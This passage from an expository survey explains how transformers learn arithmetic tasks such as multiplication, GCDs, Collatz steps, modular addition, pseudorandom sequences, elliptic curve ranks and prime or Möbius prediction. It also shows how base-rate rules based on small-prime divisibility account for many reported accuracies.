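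A transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the previous position. Without spaces, that position usually holds another digit, so the same state has to represent one digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because the state there doesn't also have to represent a digit, though they have not ruled out that the extra positions help by allowing more computation. They found that the state at each space represents the carry as an angle on a ring. When they replaced the state at the space for column 3 with one from a problem with a different carry, the output digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases.

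The comparison is limited because the format without spaces was run only once and the training data was chosen to include plenty of problems with many carries. Written steps were still more effective, reaching 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, compared with 89% after 100,000.

The network again learned the middle digits last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) similarly reports that when one factor has a single digit, transformers learn the digits of the product from both ends inwards. For addition, they learn the leftmost digit first. The school method works from right to left for both operations, so these networks do not learn the digits in the order a person would compute them.

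Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard to learn because the numbers are written in a row. Wei arranged all the products of pairs of binary digits in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network solved every test problem, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers also learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed on larger numbers when they had to apply the rule many times.

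The network generalised strikingly well, but it did not discover long multiplication. The grid already contained the products, and the training labels came from a program that carried out each step correctly. The result is better evidence for the value of intermediate steps than for Wei's conclusion that multiplication was never hard to learn.

### Finding the steps without labels

In most of these successes, someone who already knew the method supplied the steps. For a hidden parity, supplying them nearly gives away the answer, because the running results reveal the relevant bits one at a time.

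Reinforcement learning might make this unnecessary. A model tries different sequences of steps, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. It notes recent evidence that the statistical advantage of process supervision may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. But that advantage concerns how many examples a model needs, and the main obstacle to learning parity is computation.

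Rewarding only the final answer works badly for learning a hidden parity, because a sequence of steps with one wrong bit earns the same average reward as a coin flip. The model therefore has to find the complete set of bits by luck.

Easier examples can help a model learn to use intermediate steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified one-layer transformer that had to follow a path through a graph, a task it could not solve without written steps. They proved that rewarding only the final answer leads the model to follow the path one point at a time, provided that enough training examples have short paths. The method it learns also works on longer paths. Learning becomes infeasible as the share of short examples goes to zero.

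Another approach is to give the model part of the solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of parities in which each result combines the previous result with two new bits. The training method, AdaBack, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to complete, and reveals less as the model's rewards improve. The model learned the task from a limited number of examples, but the method still needs correct solutions to train on.

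In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model first trains on a mixture of sequences, some containing only the bits and their parity and others also containing the running products. The model has therefore already seen the running products when reinforcement learning begins, and only has to learn to use them more often. One of the rewards in the study requires any steps the model writes to be correct, as well as the final answer.

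There is also evidence that transformers do not discover Gaussian elimination on their own. In *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) trained transformers from scratch to read a list of labelled examples of an unknown function and predict the label of a new input. They nearly matched the best possible algorithms on several simple families of functions, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on parities. These networks had to answer directly, unlike deployed systems that can write and run code.

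## Modular arithmetic, common divisors and the effect of how numbers are written

Networks can learn some kinds of arithmetic from final answers alone, including some that look harder than parity. How well they do often depends on how the numbers are written.

### One number in three encodings

In base 2, the number 1,428 is 10110010100. Its remainders after division by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are 0, 0, 3, 0 and 9, and no other number below 2,310 has the same five remainders. Each encoding makes different facts about divisibility easy to read:

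| Encoding | Easy to read | Requires every digit or remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | Divisible by 4 but not by 8, because it ends in exactly two zeros | Divisibility by 3, 5, 7 or 11 |
| Base 10 | Divisible by 2 but not by 5 (last digit), and by 4 (last two digits) | Divisibility by 3, 7 or 11 |
| Remainders | Divisible by 2, 3 and 7, but not by 5 or 11 | Divisibility by 4, and the size of the number |

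Every number equals its last digit plus a multiple of the base. A divisor of the base always divides that multiple, so it divides the number exactly when it divides the last digit. Similarly, a divisor of the base's square divides the number exactly when it divides the number formed by the last two digits.

If a divisor has no factor in common with the base, the remainder depends on every digit. For example, changing one binary digit changes a number by a power of 2, which is never a multiple of 3, so changing any one digit of a multiple of 3 gives a number that isn't a multiple of 3. On multiples of 3, testing divisibility by 3 is therefore as sensitive to single-digit changes as parity is, and this sensitivity makes parity hard for transformers.

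Transformers struggle to recover a number from its remainders, which also serve as the input in some experiments on the Möbius function. In *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, Huang (2026) gives the example of finding the smallest number that leaves remainder 1 modulo 101 and 23 modulo 103, which is 9,293. This is hard for a transformer even if the input includes the two moduli. Huang reports that the task becomes much easier if each remainder has its own embedding table, which converts input symbols into lists of numbers. The network then no longer treats a 1 modulo 101 and a 1 modulo 103 as the same symbol.

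### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the largest integer that divides both. Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to compute it for random pairs of integers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. Two random integers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), so a model that always answers 1 is right about 61% of the time.

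Each network learns a list of divisors and outputs the largest one that divides both numbers. In base 10, the list contains every product of a number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and a number from {1, 5, 25}. The network therefore outputs 5 when the true GCD is 15, and 1 when it is 7. It gives the same output, right or wrong, for almost every pair with the same GCD.

This rule accounts for the accuracy in each base. If a network can recognise only the primes that divide its base, it is right when the GCD has no other prime factors. The chance of this is the product of (1 − 1/p²) over all the other primes p. For base 10, it is 0.608 / (3/4 × 24/25), or 84.4%. The same calculation for other bases gives:

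| Base | Its prime factors | Accuracy expected from the rule | Measured accuracy | GCDs from 1 to 100 learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

Changing the base from 30 to 31 lowers the network's accuracy almost to that of a constant guess. The network's size matters far less. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with about 300,000 parameters reached 93.3%, and a 24-layer one with 714 million reached 93.4%. The table also shows that accuracy can be misleading. Because large GCDs are rare, the network is right on nearly 97% of random pairs in base 420 even though it has learned only 38 of the first 100 GCDs.

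The networks learn divisors in sudden steps. In base 30, the network at first recognised GCDs that were products of one number from each of the sets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}. It learned 25 after about 50 epochs of 300,000 examples each, 8 after about 220, and 27 after 660. Each new prime power adds several GCDs at once, because the network also recognises its products with divisors it has already learned.

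In large bases, networks sometimes also learn small primes that do not divide the base. In base 1000, the training loss was flat for about 100 epochs. Accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and accuracy on pairs whose GCD is a larger multiple of 3 rose soon after. Networks usually learn small primes and their powers roughly in order of size. Charton compares this to a sieve, which sorts numbers by divisibility by one prime after another. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, instead uses repeated division with remainder and finds the GCD without finding any prime factors.

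The choice of training examples also has a large effect. When pairs are drawn uniformly, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, so training almost never includes an easy case such as 6 and 9. Charton instead drew the logarithm of each number uniformly, which produces about as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. In base 10, the number of GCDs learned rose from 13 to 48, even though the test pairs were still uniform. When Charton also made large GCDs more common in training, networks using bases above 1000 learned up to 91 of the first 100.

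Making all GCDs equally common in the training data made accuracy unstable. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs was 81% after one epoch, 6% after the next and 4% after the one after that. The network still sorted the pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. In ordinary training, the network settles on the correct answer for each group, the smallest GCD, because it is also the most common. With equal frequencies, the smallest GCD loses that advantage, and accuracy drops by about 61 percentage points whenever the network's answer for the largest group is not 1.

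### The Collatz sequence

The Collatz sequence replaces an even number n by n/2 and an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to make several of these steps at once. Given an odd number, the model must output the result of applying the odd rule until the number is even, then halving it until it is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and then 13, so the correct output is 13.

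If the calculation has u upward steps and h halvings, the answer is

((3/2)ᵘ · (n + 1) − 1) / 2ʰ

The number of upward steps, u, equals the number of consecutive 1s at the right-hand end of n in binary. For 7, which is 111 in binary, u is 3. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last u + h + 1 binary digits determine both u and h.

They trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with n up to 10¹². Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7%, and base 10 reached between 95% and 99%. Every even base except 38 reached at least 88%, but among the odd bases only 33 did. Many odd bases ended at one of a few levels:

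| Pairs (u, h) learned | Share of inputs | Bases near this level |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| The above and (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
| The above, (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| The above, (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 and others |

The levels are the same across bases because each network learns one pair (u, h) after another, in nearly the same order, and a given pair occurs with probability 1/2^(u+h). Accuracy on each pair is close to either 100% or zero. The level at which a particular base stops is less certain, because base 7 reaches 37% rather than 70% in another set of results in the same paper.

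In most wrong answers, the network has used the right formula with the wrong value of u or h. In odd bases, the output is often exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the correct answer, because the network has halved too few times. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the arithmetic is easy to learn and that the hard part is working out how many times to repeat each step.

This explains why even bases are better, since their last digits contain information about the last binary digits. It is not known how networks in odd bases obtain that information. Charton and Narayanan tested whether transformers could learn to convert numbers between bases, and only eight of 108 networks reached 98%. In all eight, one base was a multiple of the other.

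The task was harder when networks had to predict only the pair (u, h), without the Collatz calculation. Networks in odd bases then always answered (1, 1) and stayed at 25% accuracy. Charton and Narayanan suggest that this answer is a local minimum that training cannot easily leave, because at least one of the two numbers is right 75% of the time.

Changing the training examples helped less than it had with GCDs. When Charton and Narayanan made large values of u more common, accuracy fell to almost zero in odd bases and improved only in some cases in even bases. A training distribution that helps with one arithmetic task may therefore be useless or harmful for another.

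### Modular addition

Addition modulo m works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Networks that train on only some of the m² possible sums often show grokking, which means they fit those sums long before they become accurate on the rest. Alethea Power and colleagues first described this in 2022. Charton's networks showed similar sudden jumps in accuracy, but without memorising examples, because they trained on fresh ones.

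In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. The network uses a few whole numbers j, each of which gives an angle ω = 2πj/113. For each one:

1. It represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which places a on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). For example, cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
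3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

A full turn of the circle leads back to the same point, so the method handles the wrap-around automatically. A single value of j would be unreliable, because with j = 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Other values of j give high scores to different wrong answers, but the correct answer scores highly for every j, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

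The network makes gradual progress before its accuracy suddenly improves, as with sparse parities. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method developed while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy rose when training removed the memorised answers. They trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the trigonometric method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation. Huang notes that other networks have learned variants of this method.

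These experiments usually give each number its own symbol, so the network starts with no information about digits, size or order. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is then equivalent to addition with the symbols relabelled. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 6. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the symbols are arbitrary and the starting weights treat them all alike, relabelling makes no difference to the network, so the two tasks should be equally hard to learn.

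Arbitrary symbols also limit what a network can infer about numbers it has not seen. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) removed every sum involving certain numbers from the training data. For a missing number g, the networks gave the same answer to g + h and h + g more often than chance, but not reliably. None reliably gave g as the answer to g + 0. This is not very surprising, because the training examples don't show which number an unseen input symbol represents.

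### Multiplication by a hidden number

In modular addition, the network receives both numbers as input. The task is very different if one number is hidden, as when the network must learn to compute ax modulo p from x, where p is a large prime and a is a secret number.

This is even easier than hidden parity for someone who knows the method, because one example is enough. Suppose p = 7 and the input 3 gives the output 5. Since 3 × 5 is 1 modulo 7, multiplying both sides of 3a = 5 by 5 gives a = 25, which is 4 modulo 7.

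Gradient descent has the same difficulty here as with hidden parities. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) proved that the functions for different values of a are nearly uncorrelated, with a typical correlation of about 1/√p. Very few pairs are as closely related as those for a and −a, which have a correlation of −1 because each nonzero output y becomes p − y. Adding a hidden number a would be easier to learn, because changing a by 1 changes almost every output by only 1, so a nearly correct guess of a gives nearly correct outputs.

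Takhanov and colleagues also proved that the variance of the gradient across the possible values of *a* shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*p*, apart from logarithmic factors and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The bound does not depend on how *x* is encoded, so a better base would not remove the obstacle.

The resulting limit on training is weak for small primes. When gradients are slightly inexact, training needs more than about p^(1/6) steps, which is about 10 for a 20-bit prime and 7 × 10¹² for a 256-bit one. The true limit may be stronger, because the variance measured at random starting weights fell roughly in proportion to 1/p.

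In one set of experiments, a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer was trained to predict only the last binary digit of ax modulo p, using 2,000 passes through 3,500 examples. Success became less likely as p grew. The successes with the smallest primes are hard to interpret, because many of the test inputs must also have appeared in training.

### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Hidden multiplication becomes learnable when the modulus has small prime factors and the network sees a sequence of results. A linear congruential generator produces numbers that look random by repeating the rule

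next number = (a × current number + c) modulo m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences with many values of a and c, then tested them on sequences with new values without changing the weights. The transformers therefore had to work out how to continue each sequence from its earlier numbers.

If m is a power of 2, the binary digits of these numbers repeat at different rates. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9:

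| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 | 1001 |

The last digit repeats every two numbers, the last two digits every four, and the last three every eight. A network can therefore copy the last k digits from the number 2ᵏ places back. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to do this and worked out the remaining digits from patterns among other earlier numbers. Its accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it could first look back far enough to copy another digit.

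For other moduli, the networks used remainders modulo the prime powers whose product is m. For 7,776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, these are the remainders modulo 32 and 243, and the digits of each repeat in a similar way. The networks received each number as a single arbitrary symbol, but training arranged the symbols by these remainders.

For larger moduli, numbers had to be written as digits. With digits in base 256, a two-layer transformer predicted sequences modulo 2³² with 100% accuracy for new values of a and c. The number of earlier terms it needed grew only roughly as the fourth root of the modulus m.

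Networks with at least three layers could also handle moduli up to 2¹⁶ that were absent from training. These networks estimated the modulus from the largest number in the sequence so far, and used different attention heads for different small primes. When Tao and colleagues disabled a head that grouped numbers by their remainders modulo 14, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits for the modulus 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7². Networks needed fewer terms for moduli that were powers of 2 when numbers were written in base 256, and fewer for powers of 3 in base 243.

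Tao and colleagues describe this as learning to factorise the modulus. This is much more limited than factoring large integers, because the moduli have small prime factors that occur throughout the training data. The method would not work for a large prime modulus, which would not have digits that repeat quickly.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied generators that shift, rotate and XOR the bits of a hidden number before they output part of it. Transformers could predict new sequences despite this scrambling, even when each output was a single bit. The number of earlier terms they needed grew as the square root of the modulus, faster than for the simpler generators.

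### Ranks of elliptic curves

Networks can also predict quantities that are hard to compute, such as the rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational numbers here. Its rank measures how many rational points it has. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all generated by one point and a finite set of others. Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak (2024) note in *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums* that no known algorithm finds the rank of every curve.

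For each prime p, mathematicians count the solutions of the equation modulo p, including one "point at infinity", and define

a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions)

Curves with more rational points tend to have more solutions modulo p, so their a_p tend to be lower. The Mestre–Nagao sum combines these small differences:

S = (1/log N) × sum over primes p < N of (a_p · log p / p)

S leaves out the few primes at which the curve has bad reduction. As N grows, mathematicians expect S to approach 1/2 minus the rank. The weights log p / p add up to about log N, so S is roughly a weighted average of the a_p, and raising the rank by 1 lowers that average by about 1. For p near 1,000, a_p can be anywhere between −63 and 63, so its value at a single prime gives very little information about the rank.

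A network can still predict the rank very accurately. *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks* (Kazalicki and Vlah, 2022) found that a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, did better than the individual sums on a standard database of curves. *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (Bieri, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reached 99.81% accuracy on curves with conductors up to 10,000, using the a_p for the 1,229 primes below 10,000. Always guessing the most common rank would be right about 52% of the time. The conductor roughly measures a curve's complexity, and accuracy was 98.34% for conductors between 300,000 and 310,000.

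*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies the internal workings of transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Their input was the first 128 terms of a sequence determined by the values of a_p at 31 primes. Over 50 training runs, they correctly classified 98.7% of rank 0 curves and 99.5% of rank 1 curves. Many test curves had close relatives in the training data, but the network that Konda examined in most detail was still 98.9% accurate on those that had none.

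In that network, 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer were enough to predict the rank. The neuron that best separated the two ranks gave the primes almost exactly the same order of importance as the Mestre–Nagao sum. Two other leading neurons also matched the sum closely, and two matched it only loosely. The network has therefore learned something close to the known formula, but it is more accurate than a single sum.

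Bieri and colleagues found that a weighted sum describes the network very accurately early in training and less accurately later. They also explain that when the weights are still close to zero at the start of training, gradient descent changes the weight on each a_p in proportion to the difference between the average a_p for curves of one rank and the average a_p for all curves. These differences are small, but they give each useful prime its own training signal from the first step.

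For parity, all these differences are zero, because no single bit is correlated with the answer. Losing even one relevant bit makes all the others useless. By contrast, if 1,001 independent clues are each right 55% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time, and losing a hundred of them hardly changes that.

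## What networks learn when trained on primes and the Möbius function

Networks trained to recognise primes or to predict μ(n) often beat a constant guess, and a few published accuracies exceed 90%. In most cases, divisibility by a few small primes or their squares is enough to explain the result.

### Base rates for primes

There are 1,028 primes among the numbers from 1 to 8,191, which are those with at most 13 binary digits. That is 12.6% of them, so always answering "not prime" is right 87.4% of the time. The alternative rules below answer "prime" unless a small prime divides the number:

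| Rule | Accuracy | Primes found | "Prime" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not prime" | 87.4% | 0% | none given |
| "Prime" unless 2 divides n | 62.5% | 99.9% | 25.1% |
| "Prime" unless 2 or 3 divides n | 79.2% | 99.8% | 37.6% |
| "Prime" unless 2, 3 or 5 divides n | 85.8% | 99.7% | 46.9% |
| "Prime" unless 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides n | 89.6% | 99.6% | 54.7% |

Recall is the share of primes found, and precision is the share of "prime" answers that are right. The rule with 2, 3 and 5 contains real information about primes, yet it is less accurate than the constant guess. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on primes and non-primes, avoids this problem. It is 50% for the constant guess and 92% for the rule with 2, 3 and 5.

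Checking divisibility by three small primes is enough to reach 92% balanced accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that a network recognises primes in general. A better test uses only numbers with no small prime factors, such as 7,387 (83 × 89) and 7,393 (a prime), which the rules in the table cannot tell apart.

Even a perfect score can mislead if the range is small. Every composite number below 8,192 has a prime factor of 89 or less, so a network that had learned to recognise multiples of those 24 primes would make no mistakes in that range. But it would wrongly call 9,409 (97 × 97) prime.

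### Published prime classifiers

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, trained a network on the integers up to a million and tested it on the next two million. It combined an image-recognition network with a transformer, and it found 99.94% of the primes. Its results are nearly identical to those of the rule that rejects multiples of 2, 3 and 5:

| Measure | Network | Rule with 2, 3 and 5 | Always "not prime" |
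|---|---|---|---|
| Primes found | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Non-primes rejected | 79.0% | 78.8% | 100% |
| "Prime" answers that are right | 27.0% | 25.9% | none given |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.2% | 93.1% |

The encoding probably explains this. Lee and Kim represented each integer as a single point in a cube with 150 positions along each side. Its position along one side is the integer's remainder modulo 150. Since 150 is 2 × 3 × 5², this remainder shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the integer, but it gives no information about divisibility by 7 or any larger prime.

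Lee and Kim, by contrast, argued that the network was not imitating the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn. It did about equally well when they left out all training numbers below 10,000 or moved the whole experiment to numbers just above 10¹², which they took as a sign of abstraction. But multiples of 2, 3 and 5 are equally common in every range, so a network that only rejected those would also do about equally well.

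The network's mistakes also fit the simpler explanation that it checks only for factors of 2, 3 and 5. It misclassified 71% of numbers with two prime factors as primes, but only 1.5% of those with five, which are more likely to be divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The results hardly changed when Lee and Kim raised the penalty for missing a prime from 7 to 25 times that for other errors. A network that already accepts every number without a factor of 2, 3 or 5 misses almost no primes, so a higher penalty would have little effect.

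They also cite an earlier classifier that was 84% accurate on numbers up to 9,999. If primes were as common in the test set as they are in that range, always answering "not prime" would have been 87.7% accurate.

In *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*, Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025) drew the primes as images using the Ulam spiral, a grid in which the integers wind outwards from the centre. Primes were white and all other numbers were black. An image network received a random 30% of the pixels in a block and had to reconstruct the whole block. Its accuracy was between 85% and 91%, depending on the training and testing regions, although an entirely black picture would be 94% to 96% accurate.

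Networks trained on numbers near 500 million were more accurate than those trained on numbers below 25 million. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the primes are more orderly, and so easier to learn, in the higher region. The other measures point the other way. For networks tested in the region where they trained, the results were:

| Measure | Below 25 million | Near 500 million |
|---|---|---|
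| Accuracy | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| Primes found | 45.7% | 26.3% |
| "Prime" answers that are right | 24.3% | 19.3% |

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and these figures imply that the share of pixels the network coloured white fell from about 12% to 7%. Dodgson and colleagues calculated that the growing rarity of primes would by itself raise the accuracy of random colouring, with the right proportion of white pixels, from about 88% to 90%. The network did learn something, because its "prime" answers were right about four times as often as random ones. Calling every number prime except multiples of 2, 3 and 5 would be right 3.75 times as often as random guessing, and would miss almost no primes.

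### Squarefree numbers without the concept

A short list of small squares works even better for recognising squarefree numbers, because most numbers that are divisible by any square are divisible by a small one. The share of integers that are not multiples of 4, 9 or 25 is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/25) = 0.64

and 60.8% of all integers are squarefree. Calling all the remaining numbers squarefree is therefore wrong for only about 3.2% of integers.

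| Squares whose multiples the rule rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% |
| 4 and 9 | 94.1% |
| 4, 9 and 25 | 96.8% |
| 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 98.1% |

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in his slides *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, describes a network that predicts μ(n) much better than chance. It has learned a function that gives 0 for multiples of 4 and a random sign for everything else. This function is right about 55% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering 0. Ellenberg uses the example to ask what counts as learning a concept.

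With more examples, a network could learn to reject the multiples of 9, then 25, and so on. Ellenberg asks whether such a network has learned to detect squarefree numbers, and suggests that it could be nearly 100% accurate without having learned the concept at all. Each new square requires its own examples, and these quickly become scarce. For example, only one integer in 10,201 is a multiple of 101².

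*Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* (Lowry-Duda, 2026) reports that networks given n directly soon exceed 90% accuracy at predicting whether n is squarefree, which is the same as predicting μ²(n), and eventually come close to 100%. On μ(n) itself, they soon exceed 60% and then slowly approach 70%. A network that recognised every squarefree number but guessed the sign at random would be right on the 39.2% of numbers that are not squarefree and on half of the remaining 60.8%, or 69.6% overall. These figures therefore give no evidence that the networks learned anything about whether the number of prime factors is odd or even.

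### Hiding the squares

Lowry-Duda chose an encoding that hides divisibility by small squares, to test whether a network could learn anything else. The encoding represents each number n by its remainders modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. Together these remainders determine n, but no single one shows whether 4 divides it. For example, 12 and 14 both leave remainder 0 modulo 2, but only 12 is a multiple of 4.

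The networks were transformers with four layers and about 10 million parameters, trained on 1.8 million of two million integers drawn from those up to 10¹³. Within two rounds of 100,000 examples each, they reached 70.64% accuracy on μ²(n) and 50.98% on μ(n), well above the 60.79% and 39.2% achieved by always guessing the same value. They did not improve over many further rounds. Writing the remainders in a different base made little difference, unlike in Charton's experiments on common divisors.

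The results on 20,000 test numbers show where the networks succeeded:

| Function | Correct answer | Test numbers | Predicted correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | −1 | 6,056 | 1,203 | 19.9% |
| μ(n) | 0 | 7,852 | 6,688 | 85.2% |
| μ(n) | +1 | 6,092 | 2,305 | 37.8% |
| μ²(n) | 0 | 7,836 | 4,654 | 59.4% |
| μ²(n) | 1 | 12,164 | 9,473 | 77.9% |

The network for μ(n) got more of the +1 cases right than the −1 cases, but only because it was answering +1 more often at that point in training. The sign it gave more often kept changing as training went on, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Lowry-Duda also trained networks on squarefree numbers alone, where μ(n) is always +1 or −1. Their accuracy was again around 50%, which is no better than chance because the two values are equally common.

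### Explanations that failed

The networks had found some way to tell which numbers were squarefree, and it was not obvious how. One possibility was that they partly reconstructed n from its remainders. Lowry-Duda tested this with similar transformers on related tasks:

| Remainders given | What the network had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 primes | n itself | Complete failure |
| First 100 primes | Whether n is at most 5 × 10¹² | No better than chance |
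| First 100 primes | n modulo 4 | Poor |
| First 100 primes except 3 | n modulo 3 | No better than chance |
| Second 100 primes (547 to 1,223) | μ²(n) | No better than chance |

The third result was surprising, since a number that is 0 modulo 4 can't be squarefree. The last result was the most informative because the second hundred primes also determine n, so a network that reconstructed n should have been able to use them as well as the first hundred.

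Only certain primes seemed to matter. A network given only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 predicted μ²(n) with 70.1% accuracy, almost as well as one given the remainders modulo all 100 primes. In his later talk, Lowry-Duda describes a faster way to find the important inputs, without training a new network. He scrambles some of the remainders and measures how much the accuracy falls. Scrambling had almost no effect as long as the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 stayed intact.

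### Why odd numbers are more often squarefree

The reason is a simple fact about probabilities. An odd number is never a multiple of 4, but half of all even numbers are. For the square of any odd prime, such as 9 or 25, the chance of dividing n is the same whether n is odd or even. An odd number is therefore exactly twice as likely to be squarefree as an even one. The two probabilities must average 0.608, so they are

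P(squarefree, given that n is even) = 0.405

P(squarefree, given that n is odd) = 0.811

Guessing that odd numbers are squarefree and even numbers are not is correct for 81.1% of odd numbers and 59.5% of even numbers, or 70.3% overall.

The same reasoning works for any set of primes. If n is divisible by certain primes p and not divisible by certain other primes q, the probability that it is squarefree is

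(6/π²) × (product of p/(p + 1) over the primes p) × (product of q²/(q² − 1) over the primes q)

With p = 2 alone, this gives 0.608 × 2/3 = 0.405, as above. With 2 and 3, it gives:

| n modulo 6 | Share of integers | Probability of being squarefree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 30.4% |
| 2 or 4 | 1/3 | 45.6% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% |
| 1 or 5 | 1/3 | 91.2% |

Knowing the remainder modulo 3 doesn't improve predictions of μ²(n), because the best answer still depends only on whether n is even. It does improve predictions of μ(n). The best answer for even numbers is 0. It is also 0 for odd multiples of 3, where the probability of 0 is 39.2% and the probabilities of +1 and −1 are 30.4% each. For the remaining third of the integers, which are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, guessing either +1 or −1 is right 45.6% of the time. The overall accuracy is 51.5%, slightly higher than the network achieved with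 all 100 primes.

Testing divisibility by more primes hardly improves accuracy. Lowry-Duda calculated that the best rule based on divisibility by the first 25 primes predicts μ²(n) correctly 70.34% of the time. The network's accuracy of 70.64% is within sampling error of that figure (about 0.3 percentage points for 20,000 test numbers), so divisibility by these primes is enough to explain it.

The formula also explains why the second hundred primes were useless. Divisibility by 547, the smallest of them, lowers the probability of being squarefree only from 60.8% to 60.7%, and a number below 10¹³ has at most four prime factors that large. The best answer from these primes alone is therefore always "squarefree", which is the constant guess.

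### Factorisation trees

Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, gave a network information about a number's neighbours instead of the number itself. They turned each integer into a tree with one branch for each different prime factor. If a prime has an exponent larger than 1, its branch carries a smaller tree for the factorisation of the exponent. A string of 1s and 0s describes the tree, with a 1 for each step up a branch and a 0 for each step down:

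| n | Factorisation | String |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 2³ | 1100 |
| 12 | 2² · 3 | 110010 |
| 15 | 3 · 5 | 1010 |
| 16 | 2⁴ | 111000 |
| 30 | 2 · 3 · 5 | 101010 |

The string doesn't record which primes divide n, so 6, 10, 14 and 15 all have the same string. But it shows whether n is prime or squarefree, and it determines μ(n). The strings for consecutive integers up to 10¹¹ form a long text, and Breccia and colleagues trained a transformer with 87 million parameters to continue it. The transformer used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

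The network predicted about 40% of the strings correctly, even for numbers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. A hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of sequences, got just under 10%, but that is a weak baseline. Always guessing the most common string, 101010, which represents products of three different primes, would be right for about 20% of the numbers in this range.

For primes, precision and recall were both close to 0.3. Only about 4% of numbers near 10¹¹ are prime, so this is much better than chance. The network most often confused primes with products of two different primes, much as Lee and Kim's network did.

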